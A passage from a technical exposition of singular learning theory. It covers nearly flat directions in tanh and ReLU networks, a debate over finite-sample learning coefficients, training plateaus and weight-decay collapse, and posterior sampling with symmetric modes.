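This kind of singularity doesn't create a flat direction. At either solution, any small change to the weights changes the function to first order, except for rescaling the neurons, which leaves the function unchanged at every setting. The network has twelve weights and four rescalings, so the local learning coefficient is (12 − 4)/2 = 4, the same as at an ordinary point. Like a sign flip, the crossing gives the function additional separate solutions, but no symmetry relates them.

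## Approximate symmetries and the amount of data

The flat directions so far have been exact, meaning that moving along them changes no prediction. Many neurons have directions that are only nearly flat. In a small sample the two cases look the same, and telling them apart can take a lot of data.

### A tanh neuron that is almost linear

Near the origin tanh(z) is approximately z, so a neuron with a small input weight b computes roughly abx. If it computed exactly abx, it would have the rescaling symmetry of a linear neuron, and only the product ab would matter. The first correction is cubic:

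a tanh(bx) ≈ abx − ⅓ab³x³

Two settings with the same ab can have different values of ab³, so the cubic term allows data to separate a from b.

When a = 10, b = 0.1 and the inputs come from a standard normal distribution, the entries of the Fisher information matrix are 0.00981 for (a, a), 0.962 for (a, b) and 94.3 for (b, b). Its eigenvalues are about 94.3 and 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, which differ by a factor of 39 million. For a linear neuron with the same weights, the eigenvalues would be 100.01 and exactly 0.

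The weak direction raises a and lowers b in almost the same proportion as rescaling does. Moving along the rescaling direction changes the output by only about ⅔b³x³ per unit increase in a. The Fisher matrix contains squares of such changes, so its small eigenvalue is proportional to b⁶ (about (8/3)b⁶ when b is small and a is much larger). Halving b divides this eigenvalue by 64.

Inverting the matrix gives a variance of about 413,000/n for the estimate of a. With a thousand examples the standard error is 20, twice the size of a. The formula is not accurate for errors that large, but it shows that the data contain almost no information about a. The same thousand examples determine the product ab to within about 0.05. Estimating a to within 10% takes roughly 413,000 examples.

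It takes less data to establish that the neuron isn't a straight line. As a grows and b shrinks with ab fixed, the neuron approaches a line. The best line, 0.99x, has an excess loss K of 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, so nK reaches 1 at about 32,000 examples. With far fewer examples, neurons with a = 10 and a = 1000 have nearly the same likelihood.

### Effective complexity at a finite sample size

The learning coefficient λ describes the limit of unlimited data. For finite n, a natural counterpart is λ(n), the slope of the free energy against log n with the training loss replaced by its average. This slope equals n times the posterior average of K and approaches λ as n grows.

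Suppose the prior is uniform and restricts a to between 5 and 20. Keeping only the linear and cubic terms of the neuron gives the following values.

| Examples n | λ(n), tanh neuron | λ(n), linear neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The strongly curved direction contributes ½ from the start. The weak direction contributes almost nothing until there is enough data to resolve it, and then contributes the other ½. With a thousand examples, the tanh neuron has about one effective parameter, the same as a neuron with an exact rescaling symmetry. The total contribution approaches 1 as the data grows, because (10, 0.1) is an ordinary minimum with a positive definite Hessian.

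The limiting λ can therefore give the wrong complexity for a given dataset, even when λ itself is correct. A classical parameter count has the same problem. At n = 1,000, the BIC penalty would count two parameters for this neuron, although the data constrain only one combination of them.

### Near-zero curvature in larger networks

The Hessians of trained networks typically have a few large eigenvalues and many tiny ones. In *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) attribute most of the tiny ones to symmetries that a linear network would have exactly and that the activation function breaks only weakly.

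In a two-layer linear network, inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the layers leaves the output unchanged. A network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs has 460 weights. The symmetries account for 400 zero eigenvalues, and the remaining 60 are positive, one for each entry of the 3 × 20 matrix that the network computes.

Kühn and Rosenow then introduced the nonlinearity gradually. Their activation leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 1 − δ, so δ = 0 is linear and δ = 1 is ReLU. They computed the Hessian at a perfect solution, where the weights equal those of the network that generated the targets. Twenty of the 400 eigenvalues stayed at zero for every δ, because each hidden unit's weights can still be rescaled without changing the output. Nearly all the others grew as δ², up to δ = 1.

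The square has the same origin as the b⁶ of the tanh neuron. Along a symmetry of the linear network, the linear part of the output doesn't change, so the output changes only in proportion to δ, and the Fisher matrix depends on the square of that change. Three eigenvalues grew much larger than the rest, which Kühn and Rosenow attribute to ReLU outputs being positive on average.

They also calculated, for each eigenvector of the ReLU network's Hessian, the share of its squared length that lies within the linear network's flat directions. This overlap was near 1 for the small eigenvalues and near 0 for the leading 60, apart from the three outliers. A random direction would have an overlap of 0.87.

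To test this on real data, they rescaled the inputs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, so that 100 directions of variation dominated. They then trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 128 units, which had 410,880 weights and reached 53% accuracy on test images. A linear network with the same weights would have 900 directions with appreciable curvature (100 input directions times 9 independent outputs, since the ten class probabilities must add up to 1). The 900 leading eigenvectors of the ReLU network did have near-zero overlap with the remaining directions, except for nine outliers.

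Kühn and Rosenow could compute only the top 5,000 eigenvectors. These span about 95% of the 900 curved directions, leaving about 5% for the other 400,000 or so eigenvectors. Without the input rescaling, the top 5,000 spanned 88% and the boundary was less sharp.

A random direction in this network has an overlap of 0.998, so a high overlap for eigenvectors with small eigenvalues proves little. The evidence comes from the low overlap of those with large eigenvalues. The term "symmetry" is also used broadly here. Of the 409,980 directions in the comparison set, only 32,768 come from inserting a matrix and its inverse. Another 350,336 are changes to the first layer that the later layers of a linear network would ignore, and 26,748 involve inputs that hardly vary. The experiment supports the somewhat plainer statement that a ReLU network is strongly curved in roughly the same directions as a linear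 network with the same weights.

The result weakens with depth. In a student–teacher test with three layers of weights, the overlap of the leading eigenvectors levelled off near 0.2 instead of zero, and most eigenvalues departed from the δ² law before the activation reached ReLU. In a small convolutional network, by contrast, the 11 eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues still had an overlap near 1 with the 11 expected symmetry directions, compared with a random baseline of 0.055. In that network, the treatment of the input's edges broke the symmetry, not the activation.

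Weight symmetries may not explain the rest of the spectrum. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) compares a three-layer network's Hessian at a minimum with its Hessian at a nearby, highly symmetric configuration, using data from 15 Gaussian clusters. It argues that weight symmetries generally do not capture the relevant invariances at such configurations.

### Small curvature is not always weak information

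A small Hessian eigenvalue can also appear because training stopped before reaching a minimum. For the earlier ReLU neuron with excess loss 1.25(ab − 1)², the Hessian at a = b = 1.1 has an eigenvalue of −0.525 in the direction (1, −1), which is tangent to the exact rescaling symmetry. This eigenvalue is not zero because a straight step in that direction leaves the curve ab = 1.21, along which the loss is constant. The Fisher matrix has an eigenvalue of exactly zero in the tangent direction, both at the minimum and away from it.

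Weight decay is another source of curvature. *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner, 2026) separates its effect from that of the data in a model with four weights. The model computes a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, and the targets for the two products are 1.2 and 0.8. If the loss includes only the first target, one Hessian eigenvalue is positive and three are zero. Adding the second target makes a second eigenvalue positive. At the solutions with a₁ = b₁ and a₂ = b₂, the two positive eigenvalues are 2.4 and 1.6. No additional target can make the other two positive, because they correspond to rescalings of the weights that leave both products unchanged.

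Ersoy and colleagues then add a penalty of β/2 times the sum of the squared weights. Each rescaling direction now has curvature 2β, or 0.4 when β is 0.2. The Fisher information along each of these directions is still zero, because moving along it changes no prediction to first order. The second product shrinks to zero if β exceeds 0.8, and the first does too if β exceeds 1.2.

The tanh neuron at (10, 0.1) and a ReLU neuron with a tiny penalty can therefore have equally small Hessian eigenvalues for different reasons. More data will eventually determine a and b separately in the tanh neuron, but in the ReLU neuron only the penalty distinguishes between rescaled copies, however many examples there are.

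*Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* mostly analyzes where the positive eigenvalues come from, whereas Kühn and Rosenow explain the near-zero ones. The first paper's exact results are for linear networks, and Ersoy and colleagues leave nonlinear networks as an open question.

### The argument from 128 neurons

The gap between λ(n) and its limit can be much wider when there are many neurons. Dmitry Vaintrob criticizes singular learning theory (SLT) on this basis in a forum post, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*. He objects to reading sampling estimates of λ(n), usually written λ̂, as information about the geometry of a singularity. He doesn't dispute Watanabe's theorems, and he considers the estimates well worth measuring.

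His example is a network of 128 tanh neurons with one input and no biases, so 256 weights, whose target is the zero function. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution. Any function of such an input is a sum of Hermite polynomials, a sequence of polynomials of increasing degree k that are uncorrelated with one another under the normal distribution. After scaling each to have a mean square of 1, the excess loss is half the sum of the squared coefficients:

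K = ½(c₁² + c₃² + c₅² + …)

Only odd degrees appear because tanh is odd. Vaintrob calls the terms modes. The neuron at (10, 0.1) is a small example of this. Its first mode fixes the product ab, and its third mode, which is much weaker, separates a from b.

The coefficients shrink very fast. The function tanh(x) becomes infinite at x = iπ/2, and the distance of that point from the real line sets the rate. With input weights between −1 and 1, the squared coefficients fall roughly like exp(−π√k). A mode has hardly any effect on the posterior until n is about as large as exp(π√k), so n examples can detect only the odd modes with k below (log n/π)². There are about half that many, and each can add at most ½ to λ(n). Leaving out constant factors, this gives a ceiling:

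λ(n) ≤ ¼(log n/π)²

The ceiling is 1.2 at a thousand examples and 4.8 at a million. Vaintrob took the limiting λ to be 64, reasoning that setting all the output weights to zero leaves 128 of the 256 weights free. At the rate above, the ceiling doesn't reach 64 until there are about 7 × 10²¹ examples. He concluded that the limit is irrelevant at any realistic amount of data.

Vaintrob also conjectured that λ(n) follows the ceiling up to a constant factor, so that λ(n) grows as (log n)² and the free energy as (log n)³. To check this, he estimated λ̂ by sampling at a range of values of n. Here n set the sampler's temperature, not the size of a dataset. The estimates followed the quadratic curve, which he extrapolated to a plateau at 64. He notes that sampling at low temperatures is unreliable and that his measurements could be flawed.

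### The limit is 5.65

The volume count for H neurons in the previous section gives a much lower limit. With H = 128 and i = 11 (√128 rounded down),

λ = (128 + 121 + 11)/46 = 5.65

Vaintrob's figure of 64 came from the region around zero output weights. At small tolerances, that region is much smaller than the one where neurons with small input weights cancel each other.

The quadratic curve therefore can't continue to 64 and plateau there, but the experiment may still agree with it over the range that Vaintrob sampled.

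The correction greatly weakens his proof, though it doesn't settle whether his point about scale holds. The ceiling reaches 5.65 at about 3 million examples, so it excludes the limiting value only for smaller samples. The same calculation gives the following results for other widths.

| Neurons H | Limiting λ | Ceiling reaches it at n ≈ | Same, if the limit were H/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 7,000 | 5 × 10⁷ |
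| 128 | 5.65 | 3 × 10⁶ | 7 × 10²¹ |
| 10,000 | 50 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹³ |

The required sample grows like exp(4.4 H^¼), faster than any power of H, so it is still enormous for very wide networks. But for his example of 128 neurons, it is now within the range of ordinary datasets.

But these are only lower bounds, and there is a separate reason to expect the limiting law to hold only at larger n. The volume count assumes that the posterior confines all 128 input weights to a size of about n^(−1/46). At a million examples that size is 0.74, which is hardly a restriction if the weights already lie between −1 and 1. It falls to 0.1 only at n = 10⁴⁶. Constant factors omitted from the count could change this n by many powers of ten, but it would still be impractically large. At practical sample sizes, the posterior is therefore not yet concentrated on the small input weights that determine the limit.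 λ(n) could rise past 5.65, and stay above it for a while, before the limiting law holds.

So Vaintrob is probably right that the limit doesn't describe 128 neurons at realistic sample sizes, although he stated the wrong limit and his proof no longer establishes this claim. The ceiling still implies that λ(n) is well below 5.65 at a few thousand examples.

### Replies to the argument

A commenter under *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* pointed out the error in the limit, and Vaintrob accepted the correction, which Watanabe had also emailed to him. Vaintrob replied that the fundamental issue was unchanged, because a bound on the free energy still holds up to a large sample size. The commenter was inclined to agree, but objected that the argument depends on λ growing with the width of the network. For instance, in a two-layer linear network with one input and one output, λ for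 the zero target stays at ½ however many hidden units the network has. Such a network has only one mode, so there is no long series of weaker modes to detect as the sample grows. Vaintrob agreed that λ is much lower for linear networks.

Another reader thought that a paper by Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet already deals with how λ̂ depends on the modes that the data can resolve. Vaintrob praised the paper but said it still studies the geometry of the loss, with different cutoffs, and doesn't supply the kind of theory he is asking for. The reader also separated two idealisations that the post treats as one. Singular learning theory replaces the training loss with the expected loss, and it lets n go to infinity. The Hermite argument concerns only the infinite-n limit, since it uses the expected loss throughout.

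In an earlier post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob gives a case in which the exact degeneracy is missing. A two-layer linear network has to reproduce a matrix M. Its λ is lower if some of the singular values of M, the factors by which M stretches its principal directions, are exactly zero. That lower λ applies only when n is much larger than the inverse square of the smallest nonzero singular value. According to Vaintrob, most singular values of the weight matrices in trained networks fall off gradually, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^(−α) for an α between 0.3 and 0.5.

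Such a matrix has no gap between large and negligible singular values. At any sample size, some singular values are just becoming detectable, as the cubic term of the tanh neuron is at around 32,000 examples. Vaintrob reports that treating the small singular values as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy, though he leaves out most of the calculation. He says he would be happy to be wrong, and hopes that singularities might still explain learning in some smaller set of variables than the weights.

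## Training near degenerate weights

The posterior is a distribution over all settings of the weights, whereas training follows a single path through them. Each training step moves the weights down the slope of the loss, and this slope can be almost zero near degenerate weights. Degenerate weights can therefore slow training even when the solution is somewhere else.

### The path of a linear neuron

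Take a linear neuron abx with the target tx, where t is positive, and scale the inputs so that E[x²] = 1. The excess loss is then ½(ab − t)². Gradient descent changes each weight by −η times the derivative of the loss, where η is the learning rate. For very small η, the path approaches a smooth curve called gradient flow:

a′ = b(t − ab)  and  b′ = a(t − ab)

The prime means the rate of change per unit of training time, which is the number of steps times η.

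Both aa′ and bb′ equal ab(t − ab), so a² − b² stays constant throughout training. It is conserved because the rescaling symmetry makes a · ∂L/∂a and b · ∂L/∂b equal, so the same holds for a ReLU neuron on any data. Zhao and colleagues note in their survey that with several inputs, the conserved quantity is the squared output weight minus the squared length of the input weight vector. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) gives the version for deep linear networks, where WᵢWᵢᵀ − Wᵢ₊₁ᵀWᵢ₊₁ is constant for each pair of neighboring weight matrices. The sign-flip symmetry does not produce a conserved quantity because it is not continuous.

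The starting weights therefore determine which solution training reaches on the hyperbola ab = t. With t = 1, training from (2, 0.1) ends at about (2.06, 0.49), and training from any point with a = b > 0 ends at (1, 1).

A finite step changes a² − b² slightly, multiplying it by 1 − η²(t − ab)². This change agrees with the bound proportional to η² that Zhao and colleagues give for two-layer linear networks.

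### How long the neuron takes to escape

Write u for the product ab. Its rate of change is (t − u)(a² + b²). When a = b, the sum a² + b² equals 2u, so

u′ = 2u(t − u)

This is the equation for logistic growth. Starting from a = b = δ, with δ small, the product ab reaches half the target t after a time of about log(t/δ²)/(2t). With t = 1, the time is about 4.6 for δ = 0.01 and 9.2 for δ = 0.0001.

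Starting from a smaller δ delays the drop in the loss but does not change how long the drop takes. From δ = 0.0001, the loss is still above 99% of its initial value at time 6.6. Its drop from 90% to 10% of that value takes a time of 1.8, the same as from δ = 0.01. A plot of the loss shows a plateau followed by a sudden drop.

Of the points on the cross ab = 0, only the origin causes the plateau. At (2, 0) the neuron also outputs zero, but u starts growing at a rate of 4. In general, a² + b² equals √(c² + 4u²), where c is the conserved value of a² − b², so training from an unbalanced start is faster both in leaving the zero function and in approaching the solution.

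Training can be slow even when it starts far from the origin. The product reaches half the target at time 0.56 when training starts from (0.5, 0.49), but at about 5.2 when it starts from (0.5, −0.49), because the second path approaches the saddle at the origin before moving away.

A tanh neuron behaves the same way at first, since a tanh(bx) is close to abx for small b. Near the origin, a′ ≈ E[xy]·b and b′ ≈ E[xy]·a, so a + b grows exponentially at rate E[xy] while a − b shrinks at the same rate. For the one-neuron target 2 tanh(x/2) with inputs 1 and 2, the rate is 1.985, so making the starting weights a hundred times smaller delays the escape from the origin by about 2.3 units of time.

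Later in training, every point of the hyperbola is a solution for the linear neuron, but the tanh neuron must still move along a nearly flat valley to (2, 0.5). This is a separate slow stage caused by the approximate symmetry. Near (2, 0.5) the curvature along the valley is only 0.015, so the remaining distance takes about 67 units of time to shrink by a factor of e.

If the target is zero, the origin is itself a solution, and a balanced linear neuron approaches it very slowly. With a = b, the equation is a′ = −a³. Starting from (1, 1), the excess loss falls as ½/(1 + 2T)², where T is the training time. Training from (1, 0.5) instead ends at (0.87, 0), on an arm of the cross, and the product ab falls roughly as exp(−0.75T).

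### Plateaus and the natural gradient

Input weights that point in the wrong direction can also delay the training of a neuron with two inputs. In their 2006 survey, Amari and colleagues simulated a neuron with an input weight vector of length 1 at an angle θ, a fixed bias of 0.5 and an adjustable output weight a. The target had a = 1 and θ = 0, and one run started at a = 1.5 and θ = 150°.

The slope of the loss with respect to θ contains a factor a, but the slope with respect to a does not. Training therefore quickly adjusts a to the best value for the current direction. If the neuron points the wrong way, this value is small, so θ barely changes. The weights move close to the degenerate point a = 0 and then slowly around it, although the solution is elsewhere. The loss curve had a clear plateau.

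The natural gradient, which Amari proposed in 1998, multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. This gives larger steps in directions where changing the weights barely alters the predictions. In the simulation, this removed the plateau.

The linear neuron shows why. Its Fisher matrix has no inverse, because of the rescaling symmetry, but we can invert the one nonzero eigenvalue and ignore the flat direction. The product then obeys

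u′ = t − u

and reaches half the target in a time of log 2, or 0.69, from any small start. The weights must move very fast to achieve this. From a = b = 0.0001, a single step with η = 0.1 would send both weights to about 500, so the calculation applies only to very small steps.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because it requires the input distribution and the inverse of a large matrix. Amari and colleagues describe a version that updates an estimate of the inverse during training. *Dynamics of Learning in MLP* (Amari, Ozeki and colleagues, 2018) recommends a version that takes less computation and keeps only a separate block of the Fisher matrix for each neuron.

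They also analyze the critical lines that appear when two neurons together compute what one could. Training first brings the pair close to the best single-neuron fit. Part of the line can then attract the weights while another part repels them. On the attracting part the average gradient is zero, so only the randomness of the examples moves the weights along the line, until they reach the repelling part and escape. Mathematicians call such a set a Milnor attractor.

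With two or more outputs, the attracting part disappears in general. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs and one output, the two neurons' input weights stayed closely aligned for about the first 2,000 steps, while the loss was on a plateau. With two outputs, the alignment did not rise, but the plateau was only a little shorter. Amari and colleagues attribute the remaining plateau to ordinary saddles with very small curvature.

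### A plateau, a near-solution and an overfit

The best weights for new data are usually not the best weights for the training data, so training can also reach a good solution and then leave it. Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, trained two tanh neurons without biases on the target 2 tanh(x). They drew 100 inputs from a standard normal distribution and ran two million steps of gradient descent, once with exact outputs and once with noise of standard deviation 0.2 added to them.

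Both runs first slowed down near weights at which a smaller network could compute the same function, and then came close to the true function. These early stages were nearly identical. The training loss then kept falling in the run without noise, but in the run with noise it stayed almost flat for a long time, until the network moved away from the true function to fit the noise.

Maleknia and Sato call this path "saddle, saddle, attractor". The second "saddle" refers to the true weights, but they prove that with noisy data these are almost never a critical point of the training loss. The slope there is small but not zero, so the true weights are not strictly a saddle.

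Their main theorem is that, with high probability, the best fit to the noisy data is unique up to flips and swaps. The proof treats the network's possible outputs as a smooth surface, but this set has tips and edges at functions that fewer neurons can compute. The target in their experiment is one of these functions, so the proof does not clearly cover it, although all of their trajectories converged to the same solution.

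### From saddle to saddle

Larger networks can go through several plateaus in succession. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain this with two facts. First, a critical point of a small network remains a critical point when more neurons are added, as Fukumizu and Amari had found for ordinary networks. Second, gradient flow preserves certain relations between neurons. For example, two neurons with equal weights stay equal, and a neuron whose weights are all zero stays at zero. During training, a large network can therefore act like a small one, reach a saddle, and leave it with one more effective neuron.

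This happens only if something keeps the path near such a set. In linear networks, the path stays near one because the weights grow faster along strong directions in the data than along weak ones. Suppose each direction acts like a separate balanced linear neuron starting at δ = 0.01, and the targets are 0.545, 0.273 and 0.182. The escape formula gives escape times of about 7.9, 14.5 and 20.6, so the loss falls in three stages.

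In other networks, differences between the starting weights have this effect. If the output of a unit is quadratic in its input weights, its growth roughly follows v′ = v². If two units start at 0.02 and 0.01, the smaller is still below 0.02 when the larger reaches 1, so the units grow large one at a time.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues made the directions in the data equally strong. A linear network then kept only its first plateau, but linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention mechanism in language models, kept several. Adding units shortened the plateaus in self-attention but had little effect in the linear network. Larger random starting weights shortened the plateaus in both.

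The account is weaker for tanh networks. With small starting weights, all neurons' input weights line up in the early phase, as in a linear network. But proportional weights do not stay proportional in a tanh network, so nothing guides the path to the next saddle. Zhang and colleagues think tanh networks probably lack these dynamics in general.

Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, propose that the stages are jumps between degrees of symmetry. They trained a network from very small weights, with all neurons nearly identical, and recorded when the distance between pairs of neurons passed a threshold. These moments coincided with the rapid drops in the loss. The timing fits the proposal but doesn't by itself show that symmetry causes the stages, because neurons that start out identical have to separate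 before the network can fit a complicated target.

### Weight decay and collapse

Now add weight decay of strength γ to the linear neuron:

½(ab − t)² + (γ/2)(a² + b²)

The sign flip is still a symmetry, but rescaling is not. At a minimum both derivatives are zero:

b(ab − t) + γa = 0  and  a(ab − t) + γb = 0

Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b, then subtracting, gives γ(a² − b²) = 0. Hence a = ±b, so only the balanced points on the hyperbola remain.

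For positive t and a = b, the equations give either a = 0 or a² = t − γ. If γ is below t, there are two mirror-image minima, and the neuron's slope is t − γ at both. If γ is at least t, the only solution is the origin, and the neuron collapses to zero. For negative t the same happens with a = −b, so the condition for collapse is γ ≥ |t|.

For example, with t = 1 and γ = 0.2, both weights are 0.894 or both are −0.894, and the slope is 0.8. The loss curves upward in every direction at both minima, because the penalty adds curvature along the formerly flat valley. Away from the minima, a² − b² is no longer conserved and shrinks in proportion to exp(−2γT).

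*Regularization Implies balancedness in the deep linear network* (2025) treats the same effect in deep linear networks as a search for the smallest weights that compute a given function.

For a given product u = ab, the smallest possible a² + b² is 2|u|. The penalty is therefore equivalent to γ|u|, the penalty used in lasso regression, which sets weak coefficients exactly to zero. A squared penalty on u would only shrink it toward zero.

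Just below the threshold, the weights escape from the origin very slowly. With weight decay, the balanced neuron obeys u′ = 2u(t − γ − u). For t = 1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, u takes about 35 units of time to reach half its final value, compared with 4.6 without weight decay.

The tanh neuron can also collapse to the origin, although its minima do not form a hyperbola. The curvatures at the origin are γ + E[xy] and γ − E[xy], so the saddle there becomes a minimum once γ reaches |E[xy]|. For the one-neuron target, this threshold is 1.985, and above it the origin is the global minimum.

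### Ziyin's theorem on mirror symmetries

The collapse is a case of a general result in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2023) about any loss that stays the same when the weights are reflected. The mirror is the set of weights that the reflection leaves unchanged. For a reflection that swaps two neurons, the mirror contains the settings where both have the same weights. For the reflection that flips the sign of every weight in a tanh neuron, the mirror is only the origin. The linear neuron has two more mirrors, the lines a = b and a = −b.

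The theorem has four parts.

- On the mirror, the gradient never points away from it, so gradient descent that reaches the mirror stays there. This holds for each example separately.
- The Hessian at a point on the mirror splits into one block for directions within the mirror and one for directions out of it.
- For any weights off the mirror, strong enough weight decay makes their projection onto the mirror a better solution.
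- If the curvature of the loss has a lower bound, then above some strength of weight decay every minimum lies on the mirror.

The third part holds because projecting onto the mirror always shortens the weight vector. Ziyin writes the penalty as γ times the sum of squares, without the factor ½, so in his convention the linear neuron collapses at γ = |t|/2. The lower bound on curvature fails for the linear neuron if its weights are unbounded, but the direct calculation above shows that it still collapses.

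Because of the sign flip, ordinary training cannot move a tanh neuron's weights away from the origin once they are there. Ziyin stresses that reflections cause this trapping. Continuous symmetries such as rescaling cause it only because they come with reflections.

Weight decay can cause collapse by driving weights to zero or by making two neurons identical while both remain active. When Ziyin trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, the neurons in its second-to-last layer formed groups with strongly correlated outputs. Such groups were rare without weight decay.

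Networks can lose capacity in this way. Ziyin trained linear models on a series of tasks. Models with an added rescaling symmetry lost the ability to learn new tasks, while plain linear regression did not. One remedy is to shift each weight by a small fixed random number inside the network, so that the penalty and the symmetry no longer have the same center. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024) gives a method that provably removes all discrete symmetries from the loss, including unknown ones.

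### Does weight decay remove the degeneracy?

Practitioners train most networks with weight decay, and in small tanh networks adding this penalty removes the zero eigenvalues of the Hessian. If minima in practice are nondegenerate, singular learning theory might seem to have nothing to explain, because it is a theory of degenerate minima.

Defenders of the theory reply that the penalty bends the valleys only slightly, so the original geometry should still shape training. They are right when weight decay is weak. With t = 1 and γ = 0.001, the linear neuron's loss has a curvature of about 2 across the valley and 0.002 along it, so training moves into the valley about a thousand times faster than along it.

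Weight decay can remove flat directions that come from the target rather than the architecture. The tanh neuron with the zero target has a cross of minima because of that target, and any positive γ leaves the origin as the only minimum. This contradicts a second reply, which is that weight decay does not affect such directions.

The effect of weight decay depends on how its coefficient γ changes with the number of examples n. Weight decay corresponds to a normal prior with variance 1/(nγ), so a fixed prior with variance 1 means γ = 1/n, or 0.001 for a thousand examples. The penalty then shrinks as n grows, and the learning coefficient for the zero target is still ½.

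If γ stays fixed, the prior gets narrower as n grows and the theorem no longer applies. The classical parameter count doesn't give the right effective complexity either. For a linear neuron with the zero target, the measure of effective complexity used earlier, n times the posterior average of K, is about 1/(2nγ²) for large n. With a thousand examples and γ = 0.1, this is 0.05, far below the values of ½ for the degenerate model and 1 for a regular one. Although the penalised loss is bowl-shaped, the data determine almost nothing about the weights because the penalty has already fixed them.

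### Gradient noise along a flat direction

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from one example or a small batch, so its steps are noisy. When a flat valley comes from an exact rescaling symmetry, this noise does not make the weights wander back and forth over the whole valley.

The symmetry holds for each example, so each example's gradient is perpendicular to the symmetry direction, and so is the noise. What remains is an effect of the finite step. If r is the error on the current example, one SGD step on the linear neuron multiplies a² − b² by

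1 − η²r²x²

For small η this factor is at most 1, so the weights drift towards the balanced points even without weight decay. If the outputs contain independent noise with variance 1, r doesn't vanish in the valley, and with η = 0.01 the imbalance halves about every 6,900 steps.

The posterior, which has no such drift, spreads along the valley according to the prior and the valley's width, and more data does not concentrate it at a = b. Langevin samplers can sample the posterior along the valley because they add their own noise in every direction, including the flat one.

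Single-example and full-data gradient descent also differ near the origin, where the noise in single-example steps can keep the weights near zero. Suppose xy is 1.2 for half the examples and −0.8 for the other half, so that its average is 0.2 and the neuron should learn a positive slope. Near the origin, each single-example step multiplies a + b by 1 + ηxy. At η = 0.1, a typical pair of steps multiplies it by 1.12 × 0.92 = 1.03, and the weights move away from the origin. At η = 0.5, the factor is 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96, and a − b shrinks even faster, so the weights collapse to zero. Full-data gradient descent with η = 0.5 would move the weights away from the origin, since each step there multiplies a + b by 1.1.

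Under Ziyin's general condition, the weights collapse onto the mirror if the average logarithm of these factors is negative. This collapse can happen even where the expected loss has a saddle. In his linear regression experiments, SGD with a large learning rate found sparser solutions only when he replaced each weight with a product of two weights.

With enough data, the posterior would put almost no probability on the origin in this example, because a positive slope fits better. The neuron trained with η = 0.5 stays at the origin because each example's gradient vanishes there, so the gradient noise vanishes too. Noise that doesn't depend on the gradient would push the weights away from it again, and Ziyin suggests adding such noise as another remedy for networks that have stopped learning.

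## Sampling from a posterior with symmetric and degenerate minima

A Bayesian prediction averages the network's output over the posterior. That average rarely has a formula, so statisticians usually approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). An MCMC sampler takes random steps through weight space, chosen so that in the long run it visits each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability.

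With a nonzero target, the one-neuron posterior has two mirror-image peaks. A chain rarely moves between them, but this does little harm to predictions. With the zero target, the posterior is concentrated around a cross that is far wider in some places than in others, which causes trouble for most standard methods.

### Two mirror-image modes

For the earlier one-neuron target 2 tanh(x/2), with inputs 1 and 2 and a thousand examples, the posterior has two peaks, or modes, near (a, b) = (2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5). In each mode, a varies by about 0.24 and b by about 0.09. A chain that takes small steps has to cross an axis to get from one mode to the other. The excess loss on the axis is 0.794, which makes the posterior density there lower by a factor of about exp(794), so the chain stays in the mode where it started.

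If the prior gives (a, b) and (−a, −b) the same density, a chain stuck in one mode still gives correct predictions. Every point in that mode has a partner in the other with the same output and the same posterior density, so averaging the output over one mode gives the same answer as averaging over both.

The average of the weights over both modes is (0, 0), which computes the zero function, although nearly all the posterior probability is on functions close to 2 tanh(x/2).

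Convergence checks on the weights are just as misleading. A common check is the statistic R̂, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be close to 1. If there is one chain in each mode, the chain means of a are 2 and −2, with a variance of 8. The variance within each chain is 0.06, so R̂ is √(1 + 8/0.06), or 11.6. This suggests that the chains are far from converging, even though they make the same predictions. R̂ is close to 1 when computed on the outputs f(1) and f(2).

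There are three remedies:

- **Constrain the weights.** Requiring a to be positive keeps exactly half of the posterior, so predictions don't change.
- **Relabel the samples.** After an unconstrained run, multiply both weights of each sample by the sign of a.
- **Check the outputs.** Leave the samples as they are, and never average or compare raw weights.

Constraining a to be positive causes problems when the target is close to zero. An unconstrained chain can move from increasing to decreasing functions by crossing either axis, but a constrained chain can only pass through b = 0. The constraint also makes the mean of a positive, even if the data are pure noise. Relabelling has the same effect on the mean but leaves both routes open. With more neurons, either method also has to put the neurons in order, and an arbitrary ordering rule can split a mode.

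### How many chains are enough

Mixture models have the same problem, called label switching, because the labels of their components can be swapped. Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023) prove in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* that for tanh networks of any depth, one representative of each set of copies gives the full predictive distribution, provided that flips and swaps leave the prior unchanged. With 128 hidden neurons in one layer, there are about 1.3 × 10²⁵⁴ copies. Samples can stay scattered across these copies without affecting the average, so the sampler doesn't need to avoid them.

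The relevant count is then the number of modes that compute different functions. Wiese and colleagues bound the number of independent chains needed to find them all. If there are three such modes, and a new chain lands in them with probabilities 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, their formula gives 1,274 chains for 99% confidence. The bound is very loose, since a direct calculation shows that 56 chains are enough for 99%, and the average number needed is about 13. In practice nobody knows the probabilities in advance.

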